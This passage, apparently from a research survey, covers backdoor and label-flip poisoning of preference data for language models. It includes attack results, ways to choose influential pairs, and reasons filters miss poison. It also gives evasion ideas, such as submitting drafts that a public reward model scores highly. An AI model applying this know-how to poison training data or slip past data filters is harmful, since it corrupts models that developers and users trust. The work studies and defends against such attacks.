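- **Gradient projection.** The attacker computes the average gradient over the dataset and picks the pairs whose own gradients point furthest in that direction.
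- **Semantic clustering.** The attacker takes a larger set of high-scoring pairs, groups them by the topic of their prompts, and draws evenly from each group so that the poison covers many kinds of harm.

### Results on three models

The target models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, trained for two to five passes over the data. A clean reward model rated answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. The table gives the difference in ratings after five passes. A higher number means the trigger made the answers more harmful.

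| Model | Choice of flips | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO score | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Random | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO score | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 | 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B | Random | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 |
| Gemma 7B | DPO score | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.23 |

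Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, is as effective when the pairs are chosen by score as poisoning 4% to 5% chosen at random. The Llama 2 results support this best. GPT-4 rated that model's triggered answers 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness when 0.5% of the pairs were chosen by score, and 3.43 when 4% were chosen at random. For Mistral and Gemma, it took about 1% chosen by score to approach or exceed the effect of 4% chosen at random, as measured by the reward model. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, the attack had no clear effect on Llama 2 or Mistral.

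The strength of the backdoor also depends on training settings. When 0.5% of pairs were selected by score and poisoned, the effect on Llama 2 grew from 0.78 after two passes over the training data to 2.46 after five. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, also strengthened the backdoor.

With random flips, DPO was no easier to poison than PPO, and both required about 4% to 5% of the pairs to be flipped. They differ in how much an attacker gains by choosing which pairs to flip. Against PPO, Rando and Tramèr gained little by choosing the most clear-cut pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make it harder to predict which pairs will matter. The threshold for DPO also varies, and Sanderson and colleagues needed only 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B.

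The more elaborate methods did not beat the score, though gradient projection did better than random choice. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used gradient projection to narrow the top 5% of pairs by score to 1%, the effect on Mistral fell from 4.57 to 2.82. Clustering made almost no difference (4.32 with three groups and 4.35 with ten).

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random makes them no better than coin tosses, so even an attack this large seems to have mostly cancelled the safety training rather than reversed it. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical and recommend checking whether anyone has altered the prompts.

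### Influential pairs differ between models

The attacker needs scores from a model similar to the target. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the highest-scoring pairs for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and found almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs. If an attacker used Gemma to choose 212 flips for Mistral, those flips would therefore include about 47 of Mistral's own top 212 (calculated), compared with about one if the attacker chose at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not train a model on flips chosen using a different model's scores, so they don't show how much of the attack's strength would carry over.

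Models from the same family may agree much better. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that implicit margins on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-scored answers, correlated strongly between the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. An attacker who knows which family a developer uses might therefore use a small public model from that family to choose which labels to flip. The weak overlap mainly protects developers whose base model is secret or unusual.

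### What the filters caught

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four filters against the backdoor attack on data with a 5% poisoning rate, or about 2,130 poisoned pairs. All four use measurements from a model trained on the poisoned data.

| Filter | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral: remove the 10% of pairs that stand out most along the main direction of variation in the embeddings | Mistral 7B | Did not separate poisoned from clean pairs, in either of the last two layers |
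| Gradient clustering: sort the pairs into 5 or 10 groups by their last-layer gradients and drop small, isolated groups | Llama 2 7B | Poison spread across the groups; those made up mostly of poison held only 1 to 5 pairs |
| High loss: remove the 10% of pairs with the highest loss | Mistral 7B | Missed most of the poison, whether chosen at random, by score or by gradient |
| Low loss: remove the pairs with the lowest loss | Mistral 7B | Caught about 60% of the poison chosen by score, but missed most of the rest |

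The first two filters come from work on image classifiers, where a trigger forces images into the wrong class. The last layers of the network represent the trigger strongly because it predicts that class so well. Preference pairs have no classes, and the triggered answers are ordinary answers from the dataset, with harmful content that also appears in thousands of unpoisoned pairs. This may be why neither embeddings nor gradients distinguish the poisoned pairs from the rest.

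Even the low-loss filter, which partly succeeded, would probably not have stopped the attack. If it also removed 10% of the data, it would have taken out about 1,280 poisoned pairs and 2,980 clean ones, leaving about 850 poisoned pairs, or 2.2% of the remaining data. Score-selected poison worked on Mistral at 1%, although the pairs that pass the filter may be weaker than average. The pair counts and the 2.2% are calculations. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much poison the filters caught but did not retrain a model on the filtered data.

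The defender also has to guess which end of the loss ranking to cut. The high end contains many honest pairs that are difficult for a model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs by the loss of models trained on the other half of the data. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main reason for the high loss. Dropping the hardest pairs improved the trained models, although larger models benefited from keeping more of them. A developer might therefore remove high-loss pairs to improve quality and still leave most of a backdoor in place.

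### Why poison can end up with a low loss

Suppose a clean model gives a pair a margin of 3, and the attacker flips the pair. The clean model then gives it a margin of −3 and a loss of 3.05. A model that has learned the backdoor reverses its preference whenever the trigger appears. If the reversal is complete, it gives the flipped pair a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.05. The flipped pair therefore falls at opposite ends of the ranking depending on which model computes the loss.

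The model learns the reversal quickly, because the trigger is a simpler cue than the subtle differences behind ordinary preferences and no clean pair contradicts it. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, observed the same effect in image classifiers. In all nine attacks they tried, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six it was close to zero after two passes through the training data. Stronger attacks generally made it fall faster.

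This fits the 60% result. A model can easily tell apart the answers in score-selected pairs, so once it learns the reversed labels, these pairs have a large margin and a very low loss. Many randomly chosen pairs have similar answers, so their margin is small and stays small when reversed. This keeps them in the middle of the ranking, which neither filter checks.

Li and colleagues nonetheless advise against removing the examples with the lowest loss. Their curves show averages, and some poisoned images keep a high loss. Many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 training passes. Some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a filter that catches most of them can still fail. Their method widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images during early training by keeping the loss of most examples from falling below a set level. It then isolates the 1% whose loss falls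 below that level anyway and trains the model to forget what it learned from them.

Computing each pair's loss with a model trained on the other half of the data, as Gao and colleagues did, would not fix the problem. It prevents the model from memorising the labels it scores, but a random half of the data still contains about half of the triggered pairs. The model can learn the trigger from those and then fit the triggered pairs in the other half.

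Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO steadily lowered the loss of a Pythia model on Anthropic's data but rarely changed which of two answers the model was more likely to give, at least until it began to overfit. A low loss means that training has moved the model towards the chosen answer, but the model may still be more likely to give the rejected one.

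### How a clean reference would see the same flips

None of the four filters used a model trained on trusted data. In the score-selected attack, the attacker flips the pairs with the highest margins under a clean model, so the flipped pairs have the lowest margins under that model. A reference reward model trained on trusted data should also give them strongly negative margins if its preferences are similar, which would make them easier to detect than random flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test this inference.

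A simple calculation shows how large the advantage could be. It assumes that the reference's margins on honest pairs follow a bell curve and that the reference agrees with 73% of their labels, as in the earlier filter example. The attacker flips the top 0.5% of pairs by DPO score. The table shows the share of these flips that the defender would remove, depending on how closely the reference's margins match the attacker's scores. The first cut-off drops every pair with a negative margin, which removes 27% of the honest pairs. The second drops only the pairs with the most negative margins, which removes 1% of the honest pairs.

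| Correlation between reference and attacker's scores | Flips removed, cut-off at zero | Flips removed, strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None (same as random flips) | 73% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 65% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.3 and a cut-off at zero, about 13 of the 212 flips would remain, or 0.04% of the filtered data. That is below the 0.1% at which the attack had no clear effect. With the strict cut-off, about 126 would remain, or 0.3%, and the experiments don't show whether that is enough for the attack to work.

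Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from DPO correlated only weakly with those of a separate reward model, so the correlation may well be low here too. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative margins under the reward model, so a filter using that model would keep them if their labels were flipped. A relative of the target model, trained with DPO on trusted pairs, might detect this attack better. The knowledge that helps an attacker choose which labels to flip would also help a defender find them. This defense would still need trusted pairs that are free of the trigger.

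Dropping every pair with a negative margin may also do less harm than it appears from the raw numbers, because some honest labels are mistakes. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's labels differed from 25% of the human labels in Anthropic's collection. Flipping those human labels before DPO raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%.

### Strength against visibility

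If the inference is right, the flips that do the most damage are also the easiest to find, because they contradict a clean model most strongly. An attacker could choose flips that are harder to find, but they would do less damage.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a limit on detection that puts numbers on one side of this. Suppose a defender knows the true margin *d* of a pair, sees one label for it, and considers a flipped label and an honest one equally likely beforehand. Even the best possible test then errs with probability

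$$e = \frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

where the *e* on the right is the mathematical constant. The error is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 5% at a margin of 3. The chance of being right is σ(|*d*|), which is also the weight that a flipped pair has in the DPO gradient of a clean model. Under these assumptions, the pairs that pull hardest after a flip are exactly those where a flip is easiest to recognise.

Real attacks poison far fewer than half of the labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a contradicted label is more likely to be an honest mistake than a deliberate flip unless the margin exceeds about 5.3 (calculated from the same model).

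Luo and colleagues also tested a method that flags suspicious labels during training. In simulations, it caught 70% of flips on close calls and 98% on clear ones. On a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it flagged only 30% to 31% of random flips, along with 11% to 13% of unflipped pairs. They did not test flips that an attacker had chosen for their effect.

The trade-off predates preference training. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) noted in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* that aggressive flips tend to hit examples far from a classifier's decision boundary, where their neighbours all have the opposite label. Flipping 20% of the labels in three small datasets multiplied the classifiers' error by 2.8 to 6. Relabelling each example to match its neighbours undid almost all the damage. When there was no attack, relabelling slightly reduced accuracy because it changed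 some honest labels. Paudice and colleagues left the study of attackers who try to avoid detection for later work.

A defender can use the trade-off even without a clean reference. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, rank pairs by how much a flip would shift the gradient, which is the same whether or not the label has been flipped, and drop the highest-ranked pairs. They tested this on a simplified form of DPO with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured the trained model's distance from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had flipped the highest-impact pairs, dropping them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker had chosen flips to reach a specific target model, the method reduced the distance only from 0.130, with a drift penalty alone, to 0.118. The method also discards honest pairs, which can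 do more harm than the attack when there are few flips.

The trade-off does not hold for every attack goal. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 30% of the labels used to train two small reward models. Flipping the pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the highest margins left it largely intact. An attacker who only wants to make a reward model less reliable may therefore do better by flipping low-margin pairs, which are also the hardest flips to detect. RankPoison also relied on low-margin pairs.

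For a backdoor that produces harmful answers, the attacker can choose flips from the middle of the ranking and use more of them to compensate for their weaker effect. On Llama 2 and Mistral, randomly chosen flips had little effect at 1% and a substantial effect at 4%, so avoiding the most visible pairs could require several times as many flips. Each flip would be harder to spot, but the attacker would need to control a much larger share of the dataset. An attacker who can write the outputs may avoid this problem by making the poisoned label correct, so that it doesn't conflict with a clean reference.

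## Injected pairs with well-written answers

If an injected pair has a fluent chosen answer and a weak rejected one, a reward model trained on clean data will often score the chosen answer higher, whatever else the attacker has put in it. A margin filter then keeps the pair, even if the attacker did not plan for filters.

### Steering what a model mentions

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that makes a language model mention a chosen subject and speak well or badly of it. A company might use it to promote its own product or disparage a competitor's. The attacker can add pairs to a public dataset but does not control the training. There is no trigger, so the attack can affect the answer to any prompt. The six subjects were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell, each in a positive and a negative version.

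The researchers had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite the preferred answers to existing prompts so that they mentioned the subject with the intended sentiment. PaLM 2 wrote eight drafts per prompt. The researchers discarded drafts that left out the subject or were more than one and a half times as long as the original, and kept one of the others. The results often read like the original answer with a plug at the end. For example, advice on avoiding wrinkles ends with a compliment to Coca-Cola.

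In the list below, a "wanted mention" is an answer that mentions the subject with the sentiment the attacker wants, and an "opposite mention" has the reverse sentiment. The attack uses three types of pair:

- **Wanted mention over rejected answer.** The rejected answer comes from the original pair. These pairs teach the reward model to favour the subject.
- **Wanted mention over opposite mention.** These pairs teach it to favour the right sentiment.
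- **Rejected answer over opposite mention.** These pairs teach it that silence about the subject is better than the wrong sentiment.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has about 349,000 pairs based on votes on Reddit answers, and the attack added 3,500 pairs, or 1%. The helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 collection has about 44,000 pairs, and the attack added 2,000, or 4.6%. The researchers also put the mentions they wanted the model to produce into the supervised fine-tuning data, at rates of 5.1% and 2.3%.

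The poisoned reward models, 3-billion-parameter versions of Google's FLAN-T5, were as accurate on ordinary pairs as the clean ones, at about 73% on SHP and 72% on Anthropic's data. The clean models scored an answer with the wanted mention higher than the answer people had originally preferred 64.7% of the time on SHP and 22.2% on Anthropic's data. The poisoned models did so 89.8% and 87.8% of the time, although none of their training pairs compared these two kinds of answer.

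Without the two pair types that contain opposite mentions, the poisoned models chose wanted mentions even more often (98.1% and 99.6%), but they also rewarded almost any other mention, favourable or not. An attacker who only wants publicity can therefore omit those pairs. When the researchers replaced each subject with a similar one, such as Coca-Cola with Pepsi, the rates fell to 75.4% and 63.8%. The reward models had learned to reward the specific name, and on Anthropic's data they had probably also learned to reward promotional asides in general.

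### Growth over three rounds of training

The language model, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, then went through three rounds of best-of-N training, a simpler alternative to PPO. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. The table shows how often its answers mentioned the subject with the intended sentiment, averaged over the six subjects (calculated from the paper's results).

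| Dataset and sentiment | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, positive | 9.6% | 56.7% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Anthropic, negative | 1.3% | 4.5% | 15.8% | 32.8% |
| SHP, positive | 19.3% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| SHP, negative | 6.3% | 11.2% | 11.9% | 13.5% |

The growth comes from the selection step. If 5% of a model's answers mention the subject, about 81% of batches of 32 answers contain at least one mention (calculated). A poisoned reward model tends to pick an answer that mentions the subject, so the next round starts from a model that mentions it far more often.

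Results varied widely by subject. Praise for Coca-Cola appeared in 99.9% of answers on Anthropic's data after three rounds but only 6.1% on SHP, and criticism of Pfizer never reached 1% on Anthropic's data. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted 18 of the 24 attacks as successful, meaning mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10%. Attacks always succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced wanted mentions in more than 5.3% of its samples. With one exception, attacks failed when the reward model scored the wanted mention above the original preferred answer less than 82.8% of the time.

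Users would soon notice the strongest attacks, such as one that makes a chatbot praise Shell in nearly every answer. The paper suggests that a real attacker might therefore restrict the mentions to certain prompts.

### Tests for unusual text

The researchers compared the injected answers with the originals by embedding and by shared wording to see whether a defender could find the injected ones. The injected answers were very similar to the preferred ones on both measures. The researchers concluded that anomaly detection and clustering could not easily remove the injected answers, but did not test either method.

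They also compared how often each word fragment appears in different groups of answers, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. On SHP, the distance from preferred answers was 0.108 for rejected answers and 0.319 for poisoned ones. On Anthropic's data, the distances were 0.151 and 0.271. Poisoned answers therefore stand out somewhat as a group, even if a single one looks normal.

A cruder check, searching for repeated prompts, would have flagged every injected pair in Anthropic's data along with its original, because each original pair has its own prompt and the attacker reused those prompts. In SHP, a repeated prompt would look normal because each prompt already has about nine pairs. An attacker could also avoid the check by writing new prompts.

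### What a clean reward model would keep

*Best-of-Venom* reports how often clean reward models agree with the label on each type of pair, but it does not include a margin filter. Based on those agreement rates, the table shows how many poisoned pairs would remain if a defender deleted every pair on which a clean reward model disagreed with the label.

| Type of pair | SHP: added | Clean model agrees | Remain | Anthropic: added | Clean model agrees | Remain |
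|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted mention over rejected answer | 2,000 | 79.9% | 1,598 | 1,000 | 57.7% | 577 |
| Wanted mention over opposite mention | 750 | 49.3% | 370 | 500 | 49.7% | 249 |
| Rejected answer over opposite mention | 750 | 20.1% | 151 | 500 | 42.3% | 212 |
| All poisoned pairs | 3,500 | 61% | about 2,120 | 2,000 | 52% | about 1,040 |

The filter would also delete 27% of the honest pairs in SHP and 28% in Anthropic's data. As a result, the poisoned share of the remaining data would fall only from 1.0% to 0.8% on SHP, and from 4.4% to 3.2% on Anthropic's data. On SHP, the defender would lose about 95,500 honest pairs to remove 1,380 poisoned ones. These figures assume that the clean models agree with training pairs as often as they agree with the test pairs in the paper.

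The clean models seem to respond mainly to how well an answer is written. On SHP, they preferred PaLM 2's text to the rejected Reddit answer about 80% of the time, whichever sentiment the text expressed. The filter therefore passes most of the wanted mentions and removes most of the pairs that rank a rejected Reddit answer above a mention with the opposite sentiment.

The rates are near 50% because they average positive and negative attacks, which use the same two kinds of answer in opposite order. On Anthropic's data, the clean models agreed with 64.4% of these pairs when the attacker wanted praise and 35.0% when the attacker wanted criticism. Across all three types, about 1,190 pairs would remain from an average positive attack and 885 from an average negative one.

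One of the paper's experiments shows roughly what the remaining pairs could do. It used a smaller set for Anthropic's data, with 500 pairs of wanted mentions over rejected answers and 250 of each other type, close to the 577, 249 and 212 in the table. The reward model still chose the wanted mention over the original preferred answer 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the full set, but its preference for the intended sentiment over the opposite one dropped from 91.9% to 57.5%. So this kind of filter might weaken the intended sentiment without stopping the mentions. The remaining pairs could have somewhat less effect than the ones in the experiment, since a clean model already agrees with them.

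The attacker did nothing to make these pairs pass a reward model. To get past the filter, an attacker could score all eight drafts for each prompt with a public reward model and submit the highest-scoring one, or choose prompts whose rejected answer is especially bad.

### A clean reward model as the grader

A clean reward model does better when it grades the language model's answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model pick the best answer from each batch written by the poisoned language models. After fine-tuning and after the first round, it seldom picked answers with a mention the attacker wanted, even though the batches contained some and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It picked them often only when most of the answers mentioned the subject. They did not retrain the language model on the clean model's picks, so the experiment only approximates the defense. They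 recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

The same clean reward model is more useful for ranking a batch of answers than for filtering, because a wanted mention has to outscore 31 other answers in a batch but only one rejected answer, picked by the attacker, to pass the filter. On Anthropic's data, wanted mentions outscored the rejected answer 57.7% of the time but the preferred answer only 22.2% of the time.

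This also suggests a better filter, which would compare the chosen answer with a good answer from another source. fDPO, a method for data of uneven quality, makes a similar comparison with the model's own answers. If the outside answer were as good as the original preferred one, the filter would remove about 78% of the wanted mentions on Anthropic's data. On SHP it would remove about 35%, because the clean model tended to score PaLM 2's writing higher than the most popular Reddit answers.

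### PoisonBench

PoisonBench (Fu et al., ICML 2025) measures how poisoned preference data affects 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of its experiments use DPO, and only that stage's data is poisoned. Both attacks add a trigger, a short ordinary sentence, to the prompt.

In the first attack, content injection, the attacker uses GPT-4o-mini to insert a name or topic into the chosen answer and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. The attacker poisons 3% of Anthropic's collection, and the four scenarios are Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump and immigration. The attack success rate is the share of triggered answers that mention the subject, minus the same share for a clean model.

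The other attack, alignment deterioration, makes answers worse in one respect: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. The attacker flips the labels of 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate scores for each of these qualities. The researchers measured success by how many points out of 100 a triggered answer loses on the chosen quality, as scored by ArmoRM, a public reward model.

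The table compares the smallest and largest model in six series, averaging over the four scenarios of each attack.

| Series | Sizes | Content injection | Points lost to deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B and 32B | 8.0% and 54.0% | 16.3 and 33.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B and 14B | 36.8% and 81.9% | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 9.7% and 15.0% | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 13B | 66.9% and 12.0% | 20.2 and 24.0 |
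| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | 10.6% and 8.9% | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B and 9B | 2.3% and 0.7% | 24.1 and 26.9 |

Content injection worked better on the larger model in three series and worse in the other three. Results also varied by scenario within a single model, with Llama 2 7B mentioning Tesla in 4% of triggered answers and Trump in 96%. Deterioration lowered the larger model's score by more points in every series, but larger models also started with higher scores. On helpfulness, the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 36 of its 46 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 53 of 65.

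Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate *r* from 0.01% to 5% for three of the models. They found that the logarithm of the frequency *f* with which a model mentions the subject rises in a straight line with *r*. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the formula gives only 15% more mentions than without poison, and the starting level is about six in 10,000 answers. Most of the growth comes at higher poisoning rates, so the formula does not really support the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula fits a theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, according to which an attacker may have to inject a large set of pairs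 to mislead training.

Because mentions grow steeply with the poisoning rate, a filter that removes only some of the poisoned pairs could still greatly reduce the mentions. By this formula, halving a 3% poisoning rate would cut them to less than an eighth. But for Llama 3 8B and Trump, the fitted frequency passes 100% at a poisoning rate of about 2.7%, so the real curve must flatten before then. In that flat region, halving the poisoning rate might change little.

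### How the injected answers score

PoisonBench did not test a reward-model filter either, but the researchers scored the injected answers with ArmoRM. The table gives the average scores.

| Subject | Injected answer | Original chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 59.5 | 60.6 | 55.3 |
| Trump | 57.4 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Starbucks | 60.4 | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| Immigration | 60.9 | 59.0 | 55.3 |

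All four averages are still above those of the rejected answers, and the edit widened the average margin for Starbucks and immigration. A filter that used ArmoRM would probably keep these pairs about as often as honest ones. However, averages do not show how many individual pairs would fail, and the margin for Trump is less than half what it was before the edit.

Counting names would expose this attack much more easily. In Anthropic's training data, Starbucks appears in 38 of the 160,800 chosen answers and Tesla in 56. Poisoning 3% of the pairs would add about 4,800 chosen answers that mention the name the attacker promotes. A defender could list the names that appear far more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and read a sample. The pairs with opposite mentions in *Best-of-Venom* would reduce this imbalance by also putting the name in rejected answers, but the total count would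 still jump. Common subjects are harder to spot this way, and so are attacks spread over many brands or phrasings.

The deterioration attack comes closer to poison designed to pass a quality check. The attacker picks pairs whose answers have nearly the same overall score but differ in the quality under attack. In the helpfulness attack, the chosen answers average 14.15 overall and 2.43 for helpfulness, while the rejected answers average 14.35 and 4.34. A filter based on overall quality would detect almost no conflict between the scores and the labels. Checking each quality separately would reveal the large conflict in helpfulness, but it would also flag unpoisoned pairs in which the better answer has one weakness.

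### Keeping only the top-scoring tenth

Fu and colleagues tested one data filter, and only against the deterioration attack. They kept the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and discarded the other 90%. The scores did not come from a reward model. They came from a method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, developed to choose useful examples for supervised fine-tuning. It uses GPT-2, a very small language model, to compute a ratio for each answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

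$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL stands for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A score near 1 means that seeing the prompt hardly helps GPT-2 predict the answer. The method treats such examples as difficult and worth learning from, and keeps those with the highest scores below 1.

The table shows the points lost on triggered prompts before and after filtering.

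| Quality under attack | Llama 3 8B: before | After | Qwen1.5 14B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 48.0 | 8.4 | 50.2 | 6.4 |
| Truthfulness | 14.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Honesty | 6.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Instruction-following | 46.9 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 7.6 |

On average, the losses fell by 85% for Llama and 82% for Qwen (calculated), but the smaller dataset alone might explain much of the improvement. Keeping a random tenth of the data would also have cut the number of poisoned pairs from about 3,100 to 310 and training to a tenth of its length, though the poisoning rate would have stayed at 5%. The paper does not compare the filter with random selection or count the poisoned pairs that remained, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed.

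The result also provides little evidence about content injection. A prompt about something else does not help to predict a plug for a car brand, so the plug would push the answer's score towards 1. As long as the score stayed below 1, the filter might keep such answers more often than ordinary ones. This is an inference from the formula and needs testing.

As a second defense, the researchers screened the poisoned models' answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The screening made almost no difference to the deterioration attack, probably because an answer can be unhelpful or untrue without being unsafe.

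Repair worked well once the researchers used what they knew about the attack. Before repair, the poisoned Llama 3 8B mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 triggered answers. Further training on triggered prompts with normal answers cut this to 18, and training the model to avoid the injected answers cut it to zero. A real defender would first have to discover the trigger or some of the poisoned pairs. A filter that misses most of the poisoned pairs might still catch enough of them for repair, but PoisonBench did not test repair with a small sample.

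### Twenty models instead of a filter

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried a defense against content injection that removes no data. They divided Anthropic's collection into 20 parts, trained a separate model on each with DPO, and had the models vote on each token of the answer. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.3% to 48.9%, depending on the model, the subject and the sampling settings. Voting reduced the rate in every case, to at most 5.7%.

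The method has a mathematical guarantee, because an attacker who changes one pair can corrupt at most one of the 20 voters. But with so few voters, the guarantees in this experiment covered at most nine changed pairs, and the attack changed thousands. Poison was also spread across the whole dataset, so the vote did not work by having clean models outnumber a few bad ones. The voters may have learned a weaker backdoor because each trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps would have helped separate the effect of voting from that of shorter training. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it runs 20 models for every answer.

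### Poison that comes with a better benchmark score

Attackers who inject pairs need a developer to use their dataset. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned data that improves a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data. The attacker supplies a training dataset, a benchmark, or both.

Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen and Gemma models. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered test prompts, at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%.

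DPO was much harder to attack. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's data to make the model express a negative opinion whenever a prompt concerned a certain topic, even if the user had not asked for one. They scored ordinary answers by how often a judge found them more helpful than the original chosen answers.

| Model | Attack success before DPO | After DPO | Helpfulness score before DPO | After DPO |
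|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 30% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 7% | 58.2% | 76.5% |

After training, Pythia gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But DPO can reverse which answer is more likely by making the rejected one less probable, without making the chosen one likely enough for the model to write anything similar. A defender who judged the danger by how well the model fits the poisoned pairs would overestimate it here.

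The clean pairs, rather than the poison, probably account for the higher benchmark scores, since they made up 90% of the data and each model is compared with itself before DPO. In the fine-tuning experiments that left the benchmark untouched, models improved less when the data contained more poison. A developer who tried the dataset would still see a better score and might have no clean version to compare it with.

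Wu, Hong and colleagues tested filters only on the fine-tuning data. Searching for inputs with high perplexity found 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two, at a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Searching for examples with a high loss did even worse, with AUROCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, where random guessing would score 0.5. Flagging the examples with the lowest loss instead would have separated the poison almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000 (calculated). The researchers acknowledge that reversing the filter might help.

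That success may not carry over to preference pairs with well-written answers. In the fine-tuning tasks, the poisoned output was always the same label, the same answer position or a plain refusal. A model learns such outputs quickly and then predicts them with almost no loss. A fluent, opinionated paragraph is less predictable, and in DPO the loss depends on two such paragraphs.

A clean reward model might work better against the DPO version of this attack than against *Best-of-Venom*. The rejected answer in each poisoned pair gives similar information to the chosen one without the uninvited opinion, and many annotators would prefer it. The closest figure is from *Best-of-Venom*, where clean reward models scored an answer with a negative aside above the original preferred answer only 13.9% of the time on Anthropic's data. If the BenchDoor pairs behaved similarly, a margin filter would remove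 most of them. The attacker could evade the filter by pairing the same chosen answers with worse rejected ones, but DPO would then train the model on more differences between the answers, and the model might learn less about the opinion.

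## Triggers that change their wording

Most backdoors planted through preference data respond to one fixed word or sentence. A model learns such a trigger easily, but the repetition also helps a defender find it. Two newer attacks use a property of the prompt as the trigger, so the wording differs from one poisoned pair to the next. Both still mark a harmful answer as the preferred one, so varying the trigger doesn't remove the labeling error from the data.

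### What gives a fixed trigger away

An attacker who adds the same sentence to 3% of 75,000 prompts puts 2,250 copies of it into the dataset. A developer who has noticed some prompts on which the model misbehaves can find the trigger by counting the word sequences those prompts share. A single rare word is harder to spot by counting, but it makes the text less natural. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that Rando and Tramèr's trigger raised the perplexity of prompts by 59%.

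Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *AdvBDGen*, tested two checks on two kinds of fixed trigger, a rare word and an ordinary sentence. Measuring perplexity exposed only the rare word and counting word sequences exposed only the sentence, so a developer who runs both checks should find either trigger. The developer can then drop the affected pairs, strip the trigger from incoming prompts, or retrain the model to ignore it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, also describe fixed triggers as easy to detect, and add that further training on clean data can weaken them.

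### A different trigger for every prompt

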